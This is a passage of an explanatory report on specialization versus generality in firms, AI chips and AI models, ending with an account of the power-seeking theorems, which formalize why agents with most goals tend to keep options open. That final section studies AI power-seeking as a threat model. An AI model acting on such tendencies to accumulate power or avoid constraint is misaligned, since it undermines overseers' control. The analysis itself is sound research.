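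These results are consistent with March's finding about turnover. In his simulation, a feature of the world lasts 50 periods on average, long enough to be worth learning about. Without turnover, the organization eventually stops exploring altogether. Posen and Levinthal show that more change doesn't always justify more exploration, but they don't show that an organization should stop exploring.

### Do firms that combine exploration and exploitation perform better?

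Organizational ambidexterity is the ability to exploit existing strengths while exploring new options. In their meta-analysis, *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, Junni and colleagues (2013) estimated a corrected correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance, according to Kerry and DeSimone (2019) in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*. A correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in performance between firms.

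The link was stronger in studies that relied on people's opinions of a firm's performance, and in studies that measured everything at one time. Both patterns give reason to doubt the larger estimates. Managers of a successful firm may be inclined to rate it highly on everything. Success can also pay for exploration, so a correlation at one point in time doesn't show which came first.

Other meta-analyses reached different conclusions. *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance* (2014) covered 117 studies of more than 21,000 firms and reported strong effects on performance. Kerry and DeSimone analyzed 50 studies and found that the joint contribution of exploration and exploitation explains more of the variation in performance than the separate contribution of either. They argue that earlier methods missed this by treating the two as competing or independent activities.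 But *Ambidexterity and innovation*, the largest of these analyses with 330 studies, challenges the assumption that exploration, exploitation or ambidexterity affects performance directly. It found that exploration and exploitation are linked to performance through innovation, but ambidexterity is not.

Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity*, analyzed 114 studies of 33,492 organizations and found that having separate units for exploration and exploitation helped firms of all sizes balance the two. But better balance doesn't necessarily make a firm profitable. Polaroid and Kodak both had separate digital groups and still went bankrupt.

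Overall, the evidence that combining exploration and exploitation improves performance is weak. This isn't surprising if the right amount of exploration depends on a firm's time horizon, how good its present methods are and how fast its market changes. An average across thousands of firms would include many for which more exploration was a mistake.

### Which causes are specific to human organizations?

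Some causes come from conflicts between people. Polaroid's engineers wanted to sell digital cameras, but senior managers had the authority to refuse. Levitt and March say leaders tend to credit successes to their own decisions and blame failures on others or on circumstances. Supporters of a policy that fails often conclude that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough. New leaders judge past results more harshly, so replacing leaders can make change easier. March notes that an organization in a changing world may need turnover, but each member would rather stay and have others leave.

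Beliefs can converge only in a group, but the group need not be human. March's simulated members have no careers or ambitions, yet they lose the ability to correct mistakes simply because they all copy the same organizational code.

The remaining causes apply to any agent that learns from experience, even one working alone. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* (Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) describes the trade-off between gaining knowledge and using it as one of the most basic in nature. LiCalzi and Marchiori note that it is also well known in machine learning, where the agent is an algorithm. Any learning agent can abandon a good alternative after a few unlucky results, or keep relying on outdated evidence.

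Practice can also mislead an agent that works alone, but only if it judges methods by their present results. In the airframe example, a firm that knew how quickly it would learn could compare each method's total cost over all the units it expected to make. It would then switch if it expected to make at least 55 more units, however bad the first attempt looked.

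## Why has AI computing moved from general-purpose to specialized chips?

Most chips can't be rewired after manufacture, although their owners can change the software they run. Chip designers therefore face much the same choice as Stigler's firm, between a chip that is excellent at one kind of work and one that is passable at many. For decades the general-purpose chip usually won, but it has since lost much of its ground in AI.

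### Why does a chip with fewer functions use less energy?

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop, can run almost any program because it follows a list of simple instructions. It has to fetch and interpret each instruction and find the data. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) estimate in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that an instruction to add two whole numbers uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the addition itself. A circuit that only adds saves this extra energy because it doesn't need the instruction.

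Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured this overhead for high-definition video compression. A general-purpose system used 500 times as much energy per frame as a chip built only for that task. Adding units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once cut the system's energy use to a tenth, but about 90% of what remained was overhead. The system's energy use came within a factor of three of the dedicated chip's only when it gained special units for particular steps of the compression method.

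Specialization also lets designers devote more of the chip to simultaneous calculations. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel CPU that can do 28 calculations at once with an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that can do 3,584. The GPU runs at about a third of the CPU's clock speed, so it does roughly 40 to 54 times as many calculations a second if the program uses all of it. It is slower than the CPU when each step depends on the one before. Neural networks suit GPUs because running them mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers in a predictable order.

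Getting the full benefit of a specialized chip may require new software too. Dally and colleagues describe Darwin, a chip that pieces together DNA sequences. It performs one step, alignment, 150,000 times as fast as a conventional processor. With the existing method, the whole job would have been only four or five times as fast, because memory access slowed another step. The designers switched to a method that does far more alignment and far less of the other step, which made the job over 200 times as fast. That method would be a poor choice on an ordinary computer, so the software is now specialized too.

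### How specialized are AI chips?

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and inference is running the trained network. Most large language models share a design, or architecture, called the transformer. AI chips differ in how much of this they fix in advance.

| Processor | What it can run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Almost any program | Intel's Xeon |
| GPU | Many kinds of highly parallel calculation | Nvidia's H200 |
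| Tensor accelerator | Neural networks of many kinds | Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) |
| Single-architecture chip | Models with one architecture | Etched's Sohu, announced in 2024 for transformers only |
| Fixed-model chip | One trained model | Taalas's HC1 |

How much a narrower chip gains depends on what the broader one already includes. Dally and colleagues compared the work that different chips do per joule of energy:

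| Chip | Images recognized per joule | Millions of DNA alignment steps per joule |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | about 10 | 11 |
| GPU | 71 | 256 |
| Dedicated chip | 150 | 16,279 |

The dedicated chip is 64 times as efficient as the GPU at DNA alignment but only about twice as efficient at recognizing images, because the GPU already has special circuits for neural networks. Dally and colleagues attribute even that twofold gap to the type of memory each chip uses.

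### When does a special design pay for itself?

The main drawback of a specialized chip is the cost of designing it, which buyers must cover however few copies they need. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost in 2018 at about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology, or $30 million with older technology.

Waiting for better general-purpose chips used to be a good alternative to building specialized ones. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, so a specialized chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in under two years. From 2008 to 2013 it rose by only 8% a year, and the same lead would have lasted nine years.

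Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many copies of a special chip make it worthwhile. In their model, a general-purpose chip costs $100 and its owner replaces it every four years. A special chip costs $50 to make, plus its share of the $30 million. For the price of one special chip, a user could therefore buy a series of improving general-purpose chips. The special chip is the better choice if it would do more work over the years that the series would last. With their numbers, the speed advantage it needs is

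S = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT), where T = 2(1 + 600,000/N)

N is the number of specialized chips, T is the number of years the series would last, and r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement rate of general-purpose chips. The table lists the break-even volumes and the value of T each implies.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | T | Chips needed at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
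| 100 times | 83,000 | 17 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

Slower progress in general-purpose chips reduces the required volume by more than 80% in every row. But some of the periods are unrealistically long. At 27,000 copies, a specialized chip costs about $1,160, which would buy a $100 chip every four years for 46 years, and the model includes the work the specialized chip would do over all 46 years.

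The calculation is different for a data center that will use its chips for only four years, because it can run several general-purpose chips side by side. A specialized chip that is twice as fast replaces two of them, worth $200, so it pays off only above 200,000 copies instead of 81,000. A chip that is ten times as fast pays off above about 32,000 copies, close to the figure in the table.

Rewriting software raises the required volume further. Thompson and Spanuth assume it costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a 100,000-line program and $500 million for one as large as Microsoft Office. Switching back would cost users a similar amount, so those who move to specialized chips tend to stay.

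Whether a specialized chip recovers its design cost can depend on how long its workload lasts. Suppose a design costs $500 million and saves $5,000 per chip compared with buying a general-purpose one. The firm breaks even after 100,000 chips. If it needs 40,000 chips a year but the workload lasts only two years, it saves $400 million, which is $100 million less than the design cost.

A slightly broader design might do better. If it saved only $4,000 a chip but stayed useful for four years, it would save $640 million, for a gain of $140 million. The firm would gain even more, $250 million over the four years, if it could update the narrow design after two years for $50 million and keep saving $5,000 a chip.

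### What happens to users who stay with general-purpose chips?

Sales of general-purpose chips pay for the next generation. Thompson and Spanuth argue that when some users switch to specialized chips, manufacturers have less money to improve general-purpose ones, which gives more users a reason to switch. Computing then splits into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" of applications without them.

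Some applications remain on general-purpose chips because their calculations don't suit specialized ones. Banks need fast databases and could easily pay for a specialized chip, but their customers' transactions are unpredictable and hard to process in parallel. If an account holds $125, for example, a bank mustn't approve two $100 withdrawals at once. Climate modelers could benefit from specialized chips but are too few to pay for one. Other small users might together have enough demand but can't easily coordinate, although cloud companies can help by renting out specialized chips.

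Electric motors made the same shift from general-purpose to specialized designs a century ago. In 1917 a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, while Hamilton-Beach sold an $11.50 motor that could power several household appliances. Motors didn't improve fast enough for one design to suit every use, and manufacturers now fit different motors to fans and blenders.

There is good evidence that users have moved to specialized chips. Before 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used them, and the share of newly listed machines that did then rose by about three percentage points a year. It is less clear how much this move has slowed the improvement of general-purpose chips. Around 2005, making transistors smaller stopped making them much faster, and Thompson and Spanuth consider such physical limits perhaps the most important outside cause of the change. Because of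 these limits, improvement would probably have slowed even if no users had left.

### How did Google's first TPU perform?

In 2013 Google calculated that it would have to double its data-center capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It developed the first TPU in 15 months, at an estimated cost of tens of millions of dollars.

Thompson and Spanuth report that *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) put the performance gain at seven years of Moore's law, or about elevenfold if performance doubles every two years. Thompson and Spanuth also cite a speed-up of about ten times across a range of applications.

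Google was well placed to take the risk because it was its own customer. It knew the workload and had enough demand to cover the design cost, and no outside buyer could insist on a lower price after Google had paid for the design.

### Which AI chips are in use in late 2026?

Most AI computing still runs on GPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. Custom accelerators provide less than 40%, because the remainder also includes AMD's GPUs. Even so, at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which Epoch AI attributes to Google's custom TPUs.

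The custom chips that have succeeded on a large scale are fairly broad. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium can train models as well as run them, as Dilmegani notes in *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers*. GPU makers are adding narrower products. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Nvidia licensed inference technology from the chip company Groq in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and unveiled a dedicated inference chip, the Groq 3, the following March. AMD started producing Helios, its rack-sized systems of GPUs and other chips, which it says deliver up to 30% more inference per dollar than the competition (AMD, 2026).

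Etched, which began with a plan for a transformer-only chip, had $1 billion in signed sales contracts by June 2026, according to *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July it shipped its first rack to Jane Street, a trading firm, which then led a funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion.

These sales are only weak evidence that restricting a chip to one architecture is worthwhile. The first customer is also an investor, and most of the contracts are for hardware that Etched has not yet delivered. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) describes the company's two main technologies as running chips at low voltage and sharing memory across a whole cluster. Both could also be useful in chips that run other architectures.

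Taalas went further and built a model's weights into the chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Its HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Taalas says the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative, and uses a tenth of the power. It also says the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 GPU. But a GPU usually serves many users at once, so speed per user doesn't measure a chip's total output.

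A new model requires a new chip. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was about a year and a half old when Taalas announced its results in February 2026. Taalas reduces this problem by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for each model, and says it can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months. Like the cheap update in the $500 million example, this makes each chip a smaller commitment, even though the chip itself is inflexible.

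AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD is paying partly for Taalas's two-month design process, as AI design tools make it much cheaper to start new chips. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. A data center could then use fixed chips for a model with steady demand and GPUs for everything else, as electricity companies did with hydroelectric and steam plants.

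### Why keep chips programmable?

Dally and colleagues argue that a programmable chip can get most of the benefit of specialization from a few powerful instructions. One instruction on an Nvidia GPU multiplies two small tables of numbers, which takes 128 arithmetic operations. Those operations use about 77% of the energy, so a dedicated chip could save at most about 23% on this task. For a similar instruction that uses less precise numbers, it could save at most 13%.

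These limits apply only to the multiplication. A dedicated chip may also save energy by moving data more efficiently, and it doesn't need space for functions that neural networks never use. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

An older example supports him. The MSE, a machine built to simulate electronic circuits, was 300 times as fast as a general-purpose computer of its day but could do only one kind of simulation. A later machine, MARS, used programmable parts and was about 200 times as fast as a newer general-purpose computer. It could run many kinds of simulation as well as speech recognition, and its makers produced it in five generations of chip technology.

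Programmable chips also make it faster to try something new. Dally and colleagues wrote a DNA alignment program for a GPU in one day, and it was 25 times as energy-efficient as running the task on a CPU. They needed two months to get a further fourfold gain from a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A fully dedicated chip was about 16 times as efficient as the reconfigurable one, but a new algorithm could make it obsolete.

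### Can hardware decide which ideas succeed?

Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that don't suit the available tools can look like failures for years. Hooker warns that specialized chips make unusual ideas increasingly hard to try.

The basic idea of neural networks dates from the 1950s, but it needed suitable hardware to succeed. Interest faded after the mid-1990s because computers were too slow to run even modest networks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest to 16.4%, from 25.8% for the previous year's winner. Its developers had trained it on GPUs, chips designed mainly for graphics.

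Transformers may now have a similar advantage. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives, such as generating text by diffusion, even if these would be better in the long run. This is hard to test, because an idea that performs badly on current chips may simply be a bad idea. The risk resembles the competency trap, except that the established method gains from better chips as well as from practice.

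If researchers stick with transformers because the hardware suits them, a transformer-only chip will stay useful for longer, so it is a safer investment. But if a better architecture exists, they will take longer to find it.

Researchers can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Programmable chips also help, since researchers can test a new architecture on a GPU before anyone pays to design a chip for it.

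## Do specialized AI models outperform general ones?

An AI model is easier to change than a chip, because a developer can train it further on something narrower. But the computing time already used for training can't be recovered, and a model has a limited number of weights in which to store what it learns. Developers therefore have to decide how much of that computing time and storage to devote to a broad range of tasks.

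There are several ways to make a specialized model. A developer can train one from the start for a single task, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More often, the developer fine-tunes a general model by training it further on, say, medical texts. A company can also connect an unchanged general model to a library of medical papers that it searches before answering. Evidence about one of these methods may not apply to the others.

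### Why might a specialist do better?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI should specialize, partly because resources are limited. If a developer spread a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each would get almost none. Because all tasks share the same weights, training that improves performance on one can also worsen it on another, a problem known as negative transfer. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, and they doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would match it at folding proteins.

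AlphaFold shows how good a specialist can be, but the argument doesn't compare it with a general model given the same data and budget. Training on one task can also help with another, as when a model learns English grammar from novels and uses it to read medical reports. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a general model could keep up by specializing internally. Mixture-of-experts models do something like this, since they contain many sets of weights and use only a few of them for each piece of text.

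Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no problem-solving method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

The same is true of prediction. Suppose a program is given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one possible string continues with 0 and another with 1, so every prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. But if the third digit matches the second in 90% of the strings the program receives, the rule "repeat the second digit" is right 90% of the time, and "switch to the other digit" only 10%.

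A method therefore has to make assumptions that suit the problems it will meet, but this doesn't mean that narrow assumptions are better than broad ones. A specialist does no better than a generalist when performance is averaged over every possible problem. The problems people care about are a tiny fraction of these and have a lot in common, so one method could do well on all of them. The theorem rules out a method that is best on every possible problem, but one model could still be best at both medicine and law.

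Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he argued that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of these, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human chess player ever, plays much worse than a good chess program.

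Both sides could be right, since Hassabis describes what a brain could learn without practical limits and Goldfeder and colleagues describe what it can learn with them. They may also disagree less than they seem to about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want an AI that can quickly learn to beat humans at any important task, and they think it will need broad knowledge of the world to do so. Such an AI would start general and specialize as needed.

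### Could many specialists replace one general agent?

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that a large collection of AI services could be generally capable without a single general agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would develop new services. If the collection could produce a service for any task people wanted done, it would be as capable as a general agent, but no part of it would need broad, long-term goals of its own.

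Drexler's proposal doesn't depend on specialized models outperforming general ones, because a company can run separate, narrow services for translation and programming on the same general model.

Coordination is a harder problem, and it also limits how far people and teams of AI agents divide their work. Some jobs, such as running a company, involve many connected decisions, and an agent that keeps track of all of them might do better than a set of services that each have information about only some of them. The proposal shows that general capability doesn't require a general agent, but developers might still build one if customers found it more useful.

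### Which do better in tests?

The most disputed comparison comes from medicine. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer clinicians' questions. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models.

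The expanded study used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 prompts from HealthBench (a test of realistic health conversations), and 100 questions that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospital system had asked a chatbot during their work. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written each answer. In the table, the scores for the first two sets come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

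| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Health conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) | 3.62 (Gemini) | 3.24 | 3.17 |

The first version reviewed had only the exam questions and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and that another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The general models might also have seen the questions in training. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which had never been public, and having models from three companies grade the HealthBench answers. The reviewer still thought the grading was too circular, because the three graders were also the general models being tested. Vishwanath and colleagues now treat the physicians'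 ratings as their main evidence.

Those ratings are fairly convincing, since all 12 physicians ranked the general models above both clinical tools. But the questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT chatbot, so they may be the kind that general models answer well. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, which suggests its weakness was partly presentation. Reviewers also pointed out that the researchers had to use the clinical tools through a web browser, where hidden settings may have affected the answers.

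*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

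Both clinical tools use language models themselves, but their design is secret, so the comparison can't separate the effect of specialization from the quality of the underlying model.

A test of scientific reasoning has the same limitation. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science specialists averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialist scored 29.0%. All four specialists came from one family, and Han and colleagues note that they did not separate the effect of specialization from differences in size and training. Almost half the questions also crossed the boundaries between chemistry, biology and materials science, which may have favored models with broader training.

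*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but according to the paper, such results don't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. A better test compares a general model with a specialized version of the same model.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a small Llama model with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The general version was better at identifying whether a term in a patient's record was jargon (58.8% versus 53.1%). It was also slightly better at choosing the right definition of a term (76.1% versus 74.1%), though that difference could be chance. The medical version was overconfident and too often labeled ordinary terms as jargon. Keng and Sun could close the gap by changing how strongly parts of the model influenced its answers,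 so fine-tuning seems to have distorted the model's judgment without erasing its knowledge.

Google's MedGemma, a medical version of its Gemma 3 models, did better. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma beat much larger general models at interpreting medical images and did only slightly worse on general tests than general models of its size. *PsychiatryBench* found it better than nearly all the general models at identifying specific psychiatric disorders. But it scored 81.7% for treatment plans and 87.7% for sequences of linked questions, while the best general models scored about 96%.

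Small specialized models can do very well when a task has a fixed set of answers and many training examples. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) tests models on reading a sentence with two marked names and choosing the relationship between them from a fixed list. The score combines the share of relationships a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. On seven general tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69, while a fine-tuned model with only half a billion weights reached 0.83.

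The small model had trained on up to 200,000 labeled examples, while the two large models had seen none and ran on default settings. The result therefore shows how much examples help, but not whether a small model would still win if the large ones could learn from examples too. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports a similar result from a hospital that sorted patients' requests. A tiny model trained on the hospital's data did better than a general model and a medical model that had not been trained on it. The medical model had far more knowledge of drugs and diseases than the tiny one, but no training on the hospital's categories.

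Christou and Tsoumakas also measured how much a model's score drops when it has to cover two kinds of text instead of one. Their best model for general text scored 0.844 when they trained it on general text alone, and 0.827 when they trained it on a mixture of general and literary text. On literary text, the same base model's score fell only from 0.828 to 0.825. These small losses may not come from interference between the two kinds of text, because the mixed model saw about half as many examples of each.

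### How long should specialists share their training?

A developer who wants specialized models for several subjects can save money by first training one model on all the subjects, then specializing copies of it. In the Apple study *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) worked out how long the shared training should last. They sorted web text into 16 groups by meaning, trained one model on all of it, then made 16 copies and continued training each on a different group. In use, a router reads the start of a text or question and sends it to the copy whose group is the closest match.

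If general training uses D tokens and each of the 16 specialists then uses D′ tokens, the whole project uses D + 16D′ tokens. A specialist token usually helps its one subject more than a general token does, but a general token takes the same compute and helps all 16 subjects.

Seto and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For one subject,

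L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D′^α₁ + c·D^α₂) + B/N^κ

E_Δ = E_p / {[1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁] · [1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂]}

N is the number of weights, and all the other symbols except D and D′ are constants. E_Δ is calculated from the second line, and the rest are estimated from training runs. E₀ is the loss that remains however large the model is and however long it trains. The term with A falls with more of either kind of training, and c, α₁ and α₂ determine how much general training counts toward the subject. The term with B falls as the model gets larger.

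E_Δ is the penalty for staying general. It is highest for a small model without specialist training, because the model doesn't have room to learn every subject well. It shrinks as the model grows or trains longer on its own subject. Larger models therefore gain less from splitting early, and Seto and colleagues calculated that these models need more general training before splitting helps at all. The law, fitted to models with up to 1.3 billion weights, predicted the loss of models with 2.7 billion weights with an average error of only 0.012.

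Suppose a developer has a few more tokens to spend. They can all go to the general model, or each of the 16 specialists can have a sixteenth of them. Splitting starts to pay when

16 · ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′ (at D′ = 0)

where L is now the average loss over all the subjects. In other words, a specialist token has to help its own subject 16 times as much as a general token helps the average subject. If another billion general tokens would reduce the average loss by 0.001, splitting is better only if a billion tokens for each specialist would reduce it by more than 0.016.

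But a developer with a large budget shouldn't split as soon as this condition holds. A simpler formula than the one Seto and colleagues fitted shows why. Suppose that D billion tokens of general training are worth ln D to each of the 16 subjects, and that D′ billion tokens of specialist training add ln(1 + D′/5) to one subject. The next general token is then worth 1/D to each subject, or 16/D in total, and the next specialist token is worth 1/(5 + D′) to one subject. The best plan makes 16/D equal to 1/(5 + D′), so D = 80 + 16D′.

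| Total budget (billions) | General training | General share | Training per specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| 160 | 120 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 320 | 200 | 63% | 7.5 |
| 720 | 400 | 56% | 20 |

The amount of general training keeps rising because each specialist learns less and less from more text on its own subject, so general training, which helps all 16 specialists, becomes worthwhile again. Its share of the total falls because the first 80 billion tokens all go to general training, but only half of any further tokens do.

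Two developers with budgets of 160 billion and 720 billion tokens have identical models after 80 billion tokens, but the first should split its model into specialists after another 40 billion and the second after another 320 billion. Splitting is hard to undo. Once there are 16 copies, a general lesson takes 16 times as much training, because each copy has to learn it separately. The developer with the larger budget will train its specialists for longer, so it benefits more from general training but needs to do it before the split. The best time to split therefore depends on the total training budget as well as on how much the model would gain from the next token.

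For a model with 1.3 billion weights and a budget of 720 billion tokens, the fitted law put the best amount of general training at 340 billion tokens, or 47%. The resulting specialists averaged 64.3% on eight question-answering tests, compared with 62.3% for a single model that spent the whole budget on general training. Specialists with 2.7 billion weights averaged 65.6%, slightly more than the 65.1% of a general model with 6.7 billion weights trained with about as much computing. The drawback is having to store 16 models, although only one runs at a time. Keeping only two specialists for each test lowered the average score by about one percentage point.

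### When does breadth help a narrow task?

The larger models in the Apple study needed some general training. When Seto and colleagues trained specialists with 1.3 billion weights on their own subjects from the start, the specialists did much worse than a single general model with the same total budget. But general training was worthwhile partly because 16 specialists shared it. Seto and colleagues note that a developer who cares about only one subject should train on it for as long as there is data. Such a developer needs general training mainly when data on the subject is scarce, as it is in many fields.

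Breadth helps less when tasks have little in common and the model is too small for all of them. In another experiment, Seto and colleagues trained a very small model to memorize two lists of 80,000 invented names and phone numbers. If the lists were identical, more joint training was always better. If they shared half their entries or none, accuracy was highest when joint training took up 20% to 40% of the budget. With more joint training, accuracy fell toward zero because one model could not remember both lists. Similarly, language models with only 125 million weights did better when they split from the start, as long as they trained for long enough.

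Breadth can also cause problems when a model is in use. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on tasks such as programming and web research, giving them either just the tools for that kind of task or the tools for every kind at once. With the full set, GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4 to 45.0, though newer models may cope better. The extra tools sometimes helped. On one set of difficult web searches, Claude's score rose from 16.2 to 23.1, and Li and colleagues found that agents had improved at searching by using tools meant for other tasks. A narrow service can avoid most of this problem by offering only the tools it needs, even if it runs on a general model.

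A specialized model can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than a general one, because it may cost far less to run. The smaller version of MedGemma needed about a five-hundredth of the computing used by the most expensive general model in the same comparison. Specializing can also be a small commitment, since a user who already has labeled examples can train a new model if the task changes. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned each of their smallest models in about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card.

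How long a specialized model stays useful also depends on how fast general models improve. One *Nature Medicine* reviewer suggested that general models might be ahead because they are currently improving rapidly, and that specialized medical models could overtake them if that progress slows. This would resemble what happened with chips, where specialized designs became a better investment once general-purpose chips stopped improving so quickly.

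## Do the power-seeking theorems show that agents will keep their options open?

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns agents whose goals we don't know, unlike the firms, organisms and models compared so far. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of part of the thesis: in many environments, most goals give an agent reason to keep a range of options available. Whether this means a capable AI would avoid specialized investments, which close options, depends on what "most goals" and "options" mean in the proofs.

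### How do the theorems define power?

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on that state. It then chooses an action, which leads to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, the discount rate, so a γ close to 1 means a long horizon. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes its total discounted reward.

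Power is then the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent earns from s onward. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. E averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state's power is therefore how well agents with different goals would do, on average, if they started there.

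Power defined this way depends heavily on irreversibility. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in a single step, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. For an agent with a long horizon, only moves that it can't quickly undo change its power much.

### Where would agents with random goals go?

Suppose an agent has two possible moves. The first takes it to state A, where it stays forever. The second takes it to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so the reward at the junction doesn't matter.

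Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so moving to A is best for a quarter of agents and moving to the junction is best for three-quarters. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

A shorter horizon weakens the tendency. With evenly spread rewards, the share of agents that choose the junction is 1/2 + γ/4, which is 62.5% when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, agents look only one step ahead and compare the reward at A with the reward at the junction itself, so half choose each.

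The theorems don't require random draws. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, shuffling which state gets which reward favors that action at least as often as it favors the alternative. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The junction is better in 18 of them and A in 6.

The proof swaps A's reward with B's. If A had the highest reward, B now has it. The swap therefore pairs each arrangement that favors A with one that favors the junction, so the first kind can never outnumber the second.

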